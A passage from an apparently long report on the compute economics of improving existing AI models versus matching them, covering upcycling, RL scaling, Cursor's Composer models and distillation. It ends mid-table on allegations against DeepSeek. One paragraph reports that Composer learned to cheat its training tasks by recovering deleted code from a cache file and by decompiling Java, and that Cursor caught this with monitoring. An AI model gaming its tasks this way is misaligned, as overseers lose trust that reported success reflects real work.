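Bu's small model was "lightly trained" only in terms of compute, because it had already seen most of the training tokens, whereas LongCat's had seen few. Starting from Bu's model may still have worked because so little of the final network was old. In the version without transformer layers, the old weights made up about 2% of the 7 billion weights and the other 98% started at random values, so there was hardly anything for long training to have fixed in place. When a developer upcycles a finished dense model,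 by contrast, nearly every weight begins as a copy of a well-trained one.

Not everyone agrees that developers should train a smaller model first. Wei and colleagues advise against training a dense model just to upcycle it. Liew and colleagues calculated the best way to divide a fixed budget between dense training and upcycling, and found that training one model directly was always better. But they fitted their upcycling law separately from the from-scratch law, so the first doesn't turn into the second as D₁ approaches zero, and it is a poor guide to very short first stages like LongCat's. Bu's tests are also limited, because they used OpenWebText, which has only about 9 billion tokens. By the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model of 7 billion parameters needs about 140 billion.

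### Why long training makes further progress slower

A long first stage doesn't make a checkpoint a worse place to start. In their longest comparison, Liew and Kato trained 0.5-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text, doubled their size, and then trained them on 258 billion more tokens. The loss was 2.166 for a first stage of 9 billion tokens and 2.162 for one of 74 billion. Their fitted law predicts that models with a short first stage will eventually overtake the others, but they found no clear evidence of this, even in much smaller models trained on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter. Random variation between runs hid any difference.

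Loss was falling slowly by then, so even a gap of 0.004 would have taken a lot of training to close. Judging from the earlier points on the same curve, the model with the short first stage would have needed about 19 billion more tokens. Training on them would have used roughly 60% as much compute as the extra first-stage training, though the measurement error is large enough for the true share to be 30% or 90%. Someone who already has the longer-trained checkpoint is therefore better off using it, and can expect to recover part of the extra compute but not all.

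Part of the waste comes from the learning rate, which developers lower towards the end of a run because doing so immediately improves the model. Liew and Kato got worse final results in continued pre-training and in stacking when they kept the rate low than when they raised it again. Liew and colleagues found the same in upcycling. But after the rate goes up, the loss rises before it falls.

A developer can avoid this by planning in advance to keep the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it only in the last 10% or so. A checkpoint saved just before that final stage is a slightly worse model but a more convenient starting point. Liew and Kato tested such checkpoints too. When they continued training on code, the coefficient of the term that slows later learning was 0.004 with both kinds of checkpoint. For stacking, it fell from 0.017 to 0.009. The lowered learning rate may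 therefore account for some of the problem in growth, but it doesn't explain the slowdown in continued pre-training.

Another possible cause is loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn new things after long training. Researchers have studied this for years in networks that move from one task to another, and in RL it may explain why Agarwal and colleagues' simulated runner got worse. A "warm start" from trained weights would then have a disadvantage that a random start doesn't. In 2021, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues noticed that pre-training a language model on ordinary text could leave it less able to learn code, and called this ossification.

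Liew and Kato looked for physical signs of this in their own models. They compared four quantities that other researchers had linked to loss of plasticity:

| Quantity | Change with a longer first stage |
|---|---|
| Size of the gradients, which set the direction and strength of each adjustment | Clearly larger |
| Size of the weights | Rises and then falls |
| Unevenness of the loss during training | No clear change |
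| Curvature of the loss around the current weights | Somewhat greater, but not consistently |

Large gradients suggest that the old weights sit in a steep region for the new task, where a small step changes the loss a lot and makes progress difficult. The models slowed down even with gradient clipping, the standard protection against large gradients, which limits the size of each adjustment. So far, large gradients have only been correlated with the slowdown, and nobody has yet shown that making them smaller would remove it.

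Another problem with upcycled models is that their experts begin as copies. Wei and colleagues measured how similar the experts in each model were during training. The similarity fell as the experts specialised, and the model whose experts stayed most alike had the highest loss. In the MoE trained from scratch, the similarity was zero from the beginning. Liew and colleagues suggest that the problem gets worse with a longer first stage, because each copy then starts close to the best weights for a single expert and further training changes it little.

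The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the model with the most similar experts also had the lowest learning rate, which would have slowed any change in its weights. If similarity between experts were the main obstacle, adding random noise to the copies should help, but Liew and colleagues saw no benefit from it in preliminary tests, and neither had three earlier teams. Similarity between experts also can't explain why a dense model slows down when it continues training on code, since a dense model has no experts.

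Long pre-training may even make a model harder to improve through the much shorter training that follows. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025), which Liew and Kato cite, reports a similar effect when developers fine-tune a finished model. This would matter to a holder who wants to improve a model through post-training alone. Small models trained far beyond the usual ratio of tokens to parameters would be the most affected.

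The experiments do rule out one explanation, which is repeated data. The researchers usually trained the larger model on the same web text as the smaller one, so it might have learned less because it had already seen the text. But when they used separate parts of the dataset for the two stages, the results hardly changed for either upcycling or growth.

### From small experiments to frontier models

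Almost all of these tests are far below frontier scale. The largest upcycling runs by Liew and colleagues used less than 10^21 FLOP, under 1/100,000 of the compute in the 10^26 FLOP example. The multilingual checkpoint in *ATLAS* used about 1.2×10^22 FLOP. LongCat-Flash is the exception. Its main pre-training stage used roughly 3×10^24 FLOP, but its developers didn't train a second full-size model from random weights for comparison.

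The fitted laws are a poor guide to much larger models. For a dense model with 100 billion parameters, the upcycling law gives a D* of about 0.4 billion tokens. Developers would train a model that large on far more text, so an MoE trained from scratch would catch up with the upcycled one long before the new training used as many tokens as the original. For stacking a model of the same size, Liew and Kato calculate a D* of 13 trillion tokens, which is within the range developers use. The two methods build different networks, but the more than 30,000-fold difference is probably due in large part to extending both formulas to models a hundred times larger than any in the experiments.

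It is also uncertain whether old weights become more or less valuable as models get larger. In both studies from SB Intuitions, D* falls with size, which would make old weights less valuable at the frontier. In *ATLAS*, the crossover rises with size. Both findings could be true, because D* is calculated on the assumption that the first and second stages grow together, while every checkpoint in *ATLAS* had the same 1 trillion tokens.

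A developer that already has a model can fit its own scaling laws instead of relying on published constants. Liew and Kato recommend fitting one law to small models that reuse old weights and another to small models trained from scratch, then comparing the two at the intended compute budget. Their experiments took about 3,000 GPU-hours. By the earlier estimate, a 10^26 FLOP run takes 112 million, so a developer could repeat the comparison with a hundred times as many GPU-hours, less than 0.3% of the run's total, before deciding whether to reuse the old checkpoint.

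## How far can post-training raise an existing model, and at what cost?

Continuing to pre-train an existing model saves little over training from scratch unless the intended improvement is small. Post-training can be much cheaper. DeepSeek turned its base model into R1 for about a twentieth of the base model's cost, and some earlier techniques cost less than a thousandth of the original training. But these gains were cheap partly because developers had spent little on post-training before. In 2026 the software company Cursor used several times as much compute to improve an open-weight model as the original developer had used to train it.

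### Measuring the gains in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as teaching it to use a web browser or asking it to think step by step. It compares them by estimating each technique's compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training compute a model would need to reach the same score without the technique. Gundlach and colleagues later applied this measure to parts of the network.

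Estimates of the gain from post-training rely on scores from other researchers' papers, so they are often only lower limits. One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. On questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain on those questions was therefore equivalent to increasing the training compute more than 20-fold, and the fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the original compute.

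| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Using a web browser | Over 13 on one question-answering test | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Thinking step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions with a second model | Over 26 on one mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
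| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
| Learning to follow instructions from human feedback | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the training compute. Under the earlier cost model, someone who already has the model needs at least 4C of further pre-training to get an improvement that would take five times the compute from scratch. On some tests, post-training produced the same improvement for less than 0.01C.

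The gains are narrower than those from pre-training, as the last row of the table shows. Some also move the cost from training the model to running it. Davidson and colleagues didn't know how large the techniques' combined gain would be. Most of these gains are no longer available to someone starting with a current model, because developers now routinely build in step-by-step reasoning, tool use and instruction-following. Improving a current model requires new gains, which in recent years have come mainly from RL.

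### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), this changed around September 2024, when researchers developed the techniques behind reasoning models. With those techniques, tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, for about a hundredth of the money.

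Epoch AI illustrates this with rough figures for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which might have cost $200 million in pre-training and $2 million in post-training. With the new techniques, $2 million of post-training and only $20 million of pre-training would give the same performance. The estimate of a tenfold saving in pre-training is based on limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

If OpenAI had applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself, the same amount of RL would have cost about $6 million instead of $2 million, because ten times the pre-training compute usually means a model about three times as large. A newcomer using the new techniques to match the original GPT-4.5 would have paid $22 million. Improving GPT-4.5 would therefore have cost about a quarter as much as matching it, even though training the improved model from scratch would have cost $206 million (an r of more than 9).

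With these numbers φ is about 9, which breaks the cost model's rule that φ should not exceed 1. The rule holds only if the newcomer's copy would be as good a starting point as the original. Here it wouldn't be, because the newcomer would have a small network that had already been through the new kind of RL, while GPT-4.5 was a large one that hadn't. A new post-training method can therefore make old weights worth far more than one would expect from the old model's scores. The holder gets this advantage only once per method, because the rule applies again when both models have had the same RL.

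OpenAI didn't take this route for its next flagship. It put the new techniques into GPT-5, whose final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI gives several likely reasons:

- Post-training takes a lot of trial and error, which is slower and more expensive on a large model.
- OpenAI lacked enough good post-training data to go further.
- Rivals were gaining on it, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

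Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Epoch AI's Josh You believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. The $6 million above excludes trial and error. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably cost more than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

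In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used Meta's eight Llama 3 models to estimate how scores should rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4 and scored at least as well as that trend predicts. Pre-training still worked, but OpenAI had found a cheaper way to get the next improvement.

The size of the improvement suggests that estimates of r based on pre-training alone may be unreliable. GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5 on the scale of Ho and colleagues. At the rate they measured among Llama models, a gain that large would take about 28 times the compute, but OpenAI appears to have achieved it with less compute than GPT-4.5 used. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 from scratch, it still spent more than a newcomer would have needed to match GPT-4.5 with the same techniques, but both costs had fallen.

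Epoch AI expected the cost of post-training to rise. By one estimate it cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. A developer that starts at 1% of pre-training compute and keeps that pace would reach 100% in eight months. From then on, tripling post-training compute would at least double total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

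### From a small fraction of the base model to several times as much

We can compare developers of very different sizes by dividing the compute they added after the base model by the compute used for the base model. DeepSeek's ratio is at the low end. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) put the RL for R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, at 100,000 H800 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the pre-training compute. Chips sit idle more during RL, so the share in FLOP is lower, probably 1–2% if utilisation is what Denain and Wu assume.

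The reported prices of $294,000 for R1 and around $6 million for its base model, DeepSeek-V3, cover the GPU rental for the final runs and leave almost no room for staff, failed experiments or data. If the 100,000 GPU-hours of RL for R1-Zero is 3.75% of the pre-training compute, pre-training took about 2.7 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, the RL comes to $200,000 and the pre-training to $5.3 million.

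Cursor, which makes a code editor, is at the other end. In March 2026 it released a coding model called Composer 2. Its announcement didn't mention that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer found out within hours by intercepting the editor's traffic and reading the model's internal name. Moonshot then confirmed it in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), describing Cursor's additions as continued pre-training and "high-compute RL training".

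Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, replied to the criticism by saying that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of Composer 2's total compute (The Indian Express, *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks*, 2026). If so, Cursor added three times as much compute as the base model had taken. Cursor says that its own training took 85% of the compute for the next version, Composer 2.5 (The Decoder, *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*), which is 5.7 times the base model's share.

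| Model | Added compute ÷ base compute | What was added |
|---|---|---|
| Most language models before late 2024 | 0.01 | All post-training |
| R1-Zero, on DeepSeek-V3 | 0.04 | RL only, in GPU-hours |
| Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5 | 3 | Continued pre-training and RL |
| Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5 | 5.7 | Continued pre-training and RL |

The Cursor figures are the most recent for a model close to the frontier, but they give only an upper limit on RL's share of compute, because the company hasn't published how it divides compute between RL and continued pre-training. It also hasn't said whether it measures compute in FLOP or GPU-hours. The largest developers have reported growth in RL compute but not RL's share. Khatri and colleagues report that RL compute rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, similar to the increase xAI reported for Grok 4.

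Cursor's ratio is also high because its base model took relatively little compute to pre-train. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a forum post, estimates that Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to pre-train. If K2.5 took about as much, Cursor added roughly 1.7×10^25 FLOP for Composer 2.5, a sixth of the compute in the 10^26 FLOP example. A developer that added 5.7 times the original compute to the 10^26 FLOP model would need more than the largest known training run used.

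Composer 2 improved greatly over Kimi K2.5 on the work Cursor was targeting. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports a score of 61.3% on CursorBench, a test the company made from its own engineers' work, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test that uses bugs from public software projects, it rose from 65.1% to 73.7%. But Moonshot itself reports 73.0% for Kimi K2.5, so using three times the base model's compute may have produced almost no improvement on that test.

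Developers of closed models rarely disclose whether two releases share a base, but Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that Composer 2 and 2.5 both started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. Composer 2.5 came out about two months after Composer 2, and the second round of post-training on that base raised scores by 6 to 8 points, to 69.3% on Terminal-Bench and 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual.

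That second round probably took a lot of compute. Cursor names Kimi K2.5, not Composer 2, as the starting point. It also changed the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) for continued pre-training from AdamW to Muon, which suggests that it repeated its own earlier training. If training the base took 1 unit of compute, Composer 2 took 4 in total, including the base, and Composer 2.5 took 5.7 on top of the base. Matching Composer 2 from random weights with the same methods would have taken 4 units, less than Cursor used to improve on it. If Cursor had continued from Composer 2 and used only the difference between the two models' totals, the improvement would have taken 2.7 units.

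Cursor announced that it was training its next model, a much larger one, from scratch instead of reusing the old base. It said it was working with SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, and using ten times as much compute in total. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports a range of ten to twenty times. At that scale, reusing everything in Composer 2.5 would save at most a tenth of the compute.

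### Where the gains from RL level off

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on measuring how scores rise during RL. They mainly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back. The share of correct answers R followed

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share before RL, C is the compute spent on RL, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model has made 90% of its possible gain at 9 times C_mid and 99% at 99 times C_mid, so going from 90% to 99% takes ten times as much compute as reaching 90%.

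The ceiling depends on the training method as well as the base model. The best combination of methods, which the researchers call ScaleRL, reached a ceiling of 0.61, higher than those of the published recipes they compared. One small change, using more precise 32-bit numbers in the last layer, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Many other popular changes only made the model approach its ceiling faster. Some methods that looked better on a small budget had lower ceilings, so a developer who picks a method from short tests may end up with a worse model after longer training.

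Money spent on a better base model also makes later RL more productive. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that a much larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. Cursor found something similar with continued pre-training. It trained a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, on code for three different lengths of time and then gave each version the same RL. The lower a version's loss on code before RL, the higher its reward afterwards. Three versions of one model are little evidence, but the result means that a holder can't treat pre-training as finished and rely on RL alone.

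Developers can also run out of suitable tasks. Khatri and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same roughly 52,000 problems, which may have lowered the ceiling. Cursor never used the same problem twice, but its model began to solve most of its training problems, so the company had to select and create harder ones during the run. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one kind of synthetic task, an AI agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model being trained has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass.

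The model also learned to cheat on these tasks. In one case it found a leftover cache file and reconstructed a deleted function signature from it, and in another it decompiled Java code to recover a missing interface. Cursor had to use monitoring tools to catch this. Building the tasks and monitoring for cheating add to the cost of improving the model, but a compute ratio doesn't include that work.

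It is hard to predict how far a model is from its ceiling. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted the score at 100,000, but their longest extrapolation covered less than a threefold increase in compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same theory of RL can produce both a curve that levels off and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, each as an approximation over a limited range. How well either one predicted later scores depended on the training problems and the test. A developer in the middle of the curve may therefore see scores rise steadily with no way of knowing when they will stop.

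### Does RL cost more with each step?

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord makes the strongest argument that post-training will soon be an expensive way to improve a model. Using benchmark data for OpenAI's reasoning models, he compares doing more reinforcement learning (RL) with letting a finished model write more before it answers. He finds that a developer typically needs 10,000 times as much RL to get the same gain as from 100 times as much writing.

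*How well does RL scale?*, an essay version of the argument, extends the comparison to pre-training. Other researchers estimate that letting a model write 1,000 times as much when it answers improves its performance about as much as 100 times as much pre-training. RL needs about twice as many orders of magnitude as writing to produce the same improvement, so it would take a millionfold increase in RL to equal a hundredfold increase in pre-training, which is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next.

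A million is 100 cubed. If the relationship also holds for smaller steps, an improvement worth m times the pre-training takes m³ times the RL. A developer whose RL has so far used a share s of the pre-training compute P then has to add

new RL = s(m³ − 1)P

| RL so far, as a share of pre-training | New RL for m = 1.5 | For m = 2 | For m = 3 | Cost of repeating the existing model's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
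| 1% | 0.02P | 0.07P | 0.26P | 1.01P |
| 10% | 0.24P | 0.7P | 2.6P | 1.1P |
| 100% | 2.4P | 7P | 26P | 2P |

Improving a model costs far less than training one from scratch to match it at 1%, even for a large step, but costs more at 100%, even for the smallest step in the table. In the second case, a new pre-training run would be a better use of the money. On these assumptions, the early reasoning models were cheap because their starting point was low.

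Ord's cube rule rests on little evidence. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, objects that there is too little data on RL scaling and that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast. The rule also conflicts with Epoch AI's earlier estimate that tripling post-training helped at least as much as tripling pre-training. By Ord's figures, matching the gain from tripling pre-training should have taken 27 times as much post-training. Both estimates could be right if early RL brought unusually large gains and later RL smaller ones, as the levelling curves of Khatri and colleagues would suggest.

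Ord also offers a reason why RL should be inefficient. In pre-training, the model learns something from every token, because it can compare its prediction with the actual text. In RL, it may write for a long time and then learn only whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries this much information:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

In reinforcement learning (RL), a pass/fail reward gives the model at most 1 bit of information per attempt, when it succeeds half the time. This falls to 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. An attempt at the most difficult current tasks can take more than a million tokens, so the model would learn less than 1 bit per million tokens. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, RL on such tasks gives roughly a millionth as much information per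 FLOP as pre-training.

Each step costs more than the last only if better models need longer tasks to keep learning, which Ord expects as systems become more independent. A low rate of information alone would not cause this increase. If RL were always a million times less informative, every step would be more expensive by the same factor and the curve would keep its slope.

Some bits are also more useful than others. Much of what a model learns in pre-training is details of wording and obscure facts, while the result of a coding task is directly relevant to writing code. By Epoch AI's figures, $2 million of the new post-training replaced $180 million of pre-training, which would be impossible if every bit were equally useful.

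Developers can also get more information out of each attempt. When Composer 2.5 tried to use a tool that didn't exist, the mistake had little effect on its final reward, because it was one of hundreds of tool calls. Cursor inserted a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities for its next words. Cursor then trained the model to give similar probabilities without the hint. The model thus received a correction for the specific mistake as well as a reward for the whole attempt.

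RL can also make a model more expensive to use. According to Epoch AI's summary of Ord's argument, RL works mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers, so the holder pays for the extra length each time someone uses the model.

### New abilities, or better use of old ones?

RL rewards a model for successes, so it can only improve the model on problems it sometimes solves. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a developer has to generate about 1,000 attempts for each success. If RL only makes rare successes common, the base model limits how far the developer can get before it has to pay for more pre-training.

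Researchers test whether RL teaches a model new abilities by letting it try each problem many times. Pass@1 is the share of problems it solves in a single attempt, and Pass@1024 is the share it solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. If RL taught new abilities, both should rise. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems and most often saw Pass@1 rise while Pass@1024 fell, meaning the trained model was more reliable but solved fewer problems than the base model when both had 1,024 attempts.

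On problems that the base model almost never solved, the result could be the opposite. On BoxNet, a planning task, RL raised the larger model's Pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Cursor reports that Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose throughout RL. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems.

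A model that solves a problem only after reinforcement learning (RL) may not have learned a new approach. Suppose the base model uses the right approach once in 10,000 attempts. It has about a 10% chance of using it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If RL raises the frequency to once in 100, the model will almost certainly succeed within 1,024 attempts, using an approach it already had. Cheng and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

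They also directly compared the approaches in 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions. After RL, the model used an average of 2.66 approaches per question, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one coding question, every base model answer compared all the pairs of positions, while 11 of the 16 answers after RL used a much faster binary search. Sixteen answers are too few to prove that an approach is new, because an approach that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 in 44% of cases.

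The holder's budget depends more on how rare an ability was before post-training than on whether it is strictly new. An ability that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts is useless to a customer, so making it reliable is a real improvement. But finding each success takes 10,000 attempts on average, which is expensive, especially if each attempt runs to a million tokens. More pre-training on relevant material may then be the cheaper way to make successes common enough for RL to work.

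RL in one field also doesn't reliably improve a model in others. Cheng and colleagues trained two models that both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks the same training data made one model better and the other worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems improved one model's coding but did not improve it on every other task. A holder who wants a model to improve in every field has to pay for tasks in each one and check for losses in the rest, while one who cares only about code, as Cursor did, can spend the whole budget on coding tasks.

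## How much does using the existing model save those who want to match it?

The cost model so far covers only a newcomer that trains without using the existing model. In practice, a newcomer can usually query the model it wants to match, and can sometimes download its weights. Training on the model's answers probably cuts the compute needed to match its broad abilities several-fold, and can cut the compute needed to match one narrow skill more than a hundredfold. Having the weights saves even more, because copying them gives an exact match at almost no cost. A developer who wants a smaller model can make one by removing some of the weights.

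### What a student learns from a teacher

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. How much the student learns from each token depends on how much of the teacher's output the student's developer can see.

Suppose a web page contains the words "add two cups of flour". In ordinary pre-training, the model reads the first four words, gives every possible next token a probability q, and receives the loss

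−log q(flour)

Nothing on the page indicates that "sugar" would also have made sense. A teacher might give flour a probability of 50%, sugar 30% and water 15%. The student's loss is then

−Σ p(a) log q(a)

where p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, and the sum runs over all tokens. From one sentence, the student learns which other words were plausible and how plausible each was. Without a teacher, it would need many recipes to learn the same thing. Researchers still disagree about why distillation works. Some think the information lies in these probabilities for the "wrong" words, while others think the teacher mainly removes noise from the learning process.

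A newcomer who sees only the teacher's written answers gets one token at a time, drawn from the same probabilities. Averaged over many draws, −log q(a) equals the sum above, so in principle the student learns the same thing. But a single draw is noisy, and "Water" would turn up only about once in seven answers, so the student needs more of them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that training on answers alone isn't distillation in the original sense. Most people now use the word for both methods, though.

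A student model can still learn more from written answers than from raw text. A textbook may give a solution in one line, but a reasoning model can write out every step, and the newcomer chooses the problems. The student also learns from each token of the answer, whereas a pass/fail reward in RL provides at most one bit of information per attempt.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured the benefit at Apple, using students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned from the teachers' full probabilities. Their losses followed

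student loss = teacher loss + k × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the student's number of parameters, and D is its number of training tokens. The factor k depends on the teacher's loss and how it compares with the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training. The formula predicted losses to within about 1%.

The teacher affects this formula only through its loss. A small teacher trained for a long time is therefore as useful as a large one trained briefly if they have the same loss, and the small one is cheaper to run.

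On a modest compute budget, the student does better with a teacher than with ordinary training on the same number of tokens. With enough compute, ordinary training catches up and then does better. The compute needed to reach that point rises with the size of the student, so a newcomer training a large model can benefit from a teacher for longer. Starting from old weights also gave a head start that a fresh run eventually overcame.

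A better teacher model doesn't always produce a better student model. Beyond a certain point, the student can't imitate the teacher well enough to benefit from its improvements, and may end up worse. A newcomer training a small model might therefore get better results by using a mid-ranking model as the teacher than by using the frontier model it wants to match.

All of this assumes that somebody has already trained the teacher. Running a model on a token takes about a third as much compute as training it on that token. Suppose the teacher is three times as large as the student and trained on three times as many tokens:

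| What the student's developer pays for | Compute, compared with ordinary training of the student |
|---|---|
| Training the student, with teacher probabilities already stored | 1 time |
| Training the student and running the teacher | 2 times |
| Training both models, and storing the probabilities for other students | 10 times |
| Training both models and running the teacher for one student | 11 times |

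In the last case, the developer could have trained the student on 11 times as many tokens instead. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training always gives the better model if the budget has to cover the teacher's training and there is only one student. Distillation saves the newcomer money because another developer has paid for the teacher. A company that distils its own flagship into several small models can also save money, because it spreads the cost of the teacher over all of them and sells the teacher as well.

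A newcomer with the existing model's weights can run it on its own chips, but one who can only send queries has to buy tokens. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), which cites Fortune, a million output tokens from Anthropic's Fable model cost $50. At that price, the 16 trillion tokens needed to pre-train the 10^26 FLOP model would cost $800 million, more than the highest estimate for the training run. Buying an existing model's answers is therefore practical for post-training, which uses far less data, but not to replace all of pre-training.

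### What R1 taught four smaller models

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. It used about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compares the results on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and one of difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond):

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA | Training compute, share of R1's |
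|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 100% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | about 95% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | about 40% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | about 20% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | about 5% |

The last column is a rough calculation based on Epoch AI's estimate of 4×10^24 FLOP for R1. It assumes that Alibaba trained every Qwen2.5 model on as many tokens as the 72-billion-parameter one, which took about 8.6×10^24 FLOP to train.

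Nearly all of that compute went into pre-training the Qwen models. Training the 7-billion-parameter model once on 4 billion tokens takes about 1.7×10^20 FLOP, or 0.02% of its pre-training compute. At Fable's price, those tokens would cost $200,000. So distillation added very little expense for a developer who already had a Qwen model. A newcomer starting from random weights would have had to pre-train the base model too. For the 32-billion-parameter version, that takes about as much compute as R1 did, and the distilled model scored lower than R1 on all three tests.

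The smaller students did save compute, but how much depends on the test. With about a fifth of R1's compute, the 7-billion-parameter model came within five points of R1 on MATH but fell 22 points short on GPQA. Epoch AI finds that, without R1, the students would have needed several times as much pre-training to reach their GPQA scores and multiple orders of magnitude more to reach their MATH scores. A likely reason for the difference between the tests is that worked examples can teach a way of solving problems, while science questions also require knowledge that 4 billion tokens can't supply.

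A developer who wants to match a model in general can't rely on the MATH figure. Evidence on broader ability is thinner:

- Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used other improvements as well as distillation, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.
- OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, judging by how fast they run. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks.

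From this, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a developer get close to a frontier model's broad abilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so by this estimate distillation would narrow the gap but not close it.

Even a fivefold saving greatly changes how matching compares with improving. Matching would cost 0.2C, so improving through pre-training would be cheaper only if r were below φ + 0.2. If the holder inherited everything (φ = 1), the limit on r would fall from 2 to 1.2. If φ were 0.3, which is closer to what experiments on old weights found, even the smallest improvement through pre-training would cost more than matching.

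New post-training methods can still make improving a model cheap compared with matching it, but distillation weakens that advantage too. In the earlier GPT-4.5 example, adding the new kind of RL cost $6 million and matching the original model cost $22 million. If distillation cut the cost of matching fivefold, it would be about $4 million, less than the cost of adding the RL. Multiplying this saving by the catch-up rate g would count part of it twice, because some of the newcomers whose models determine g had already used distillation.

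### The allegations about Claude

Companies rarely reveal whether they have trained on a rival's answers, so most of what is public comes from the rivals. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on answers from its model Claude, against its terms of service (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In June it accused Alibaba of the same in a letter to US senators (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Exame describes a further report from September, with larger numbers.

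| Company | Date of claim, and period if given | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens at 10,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
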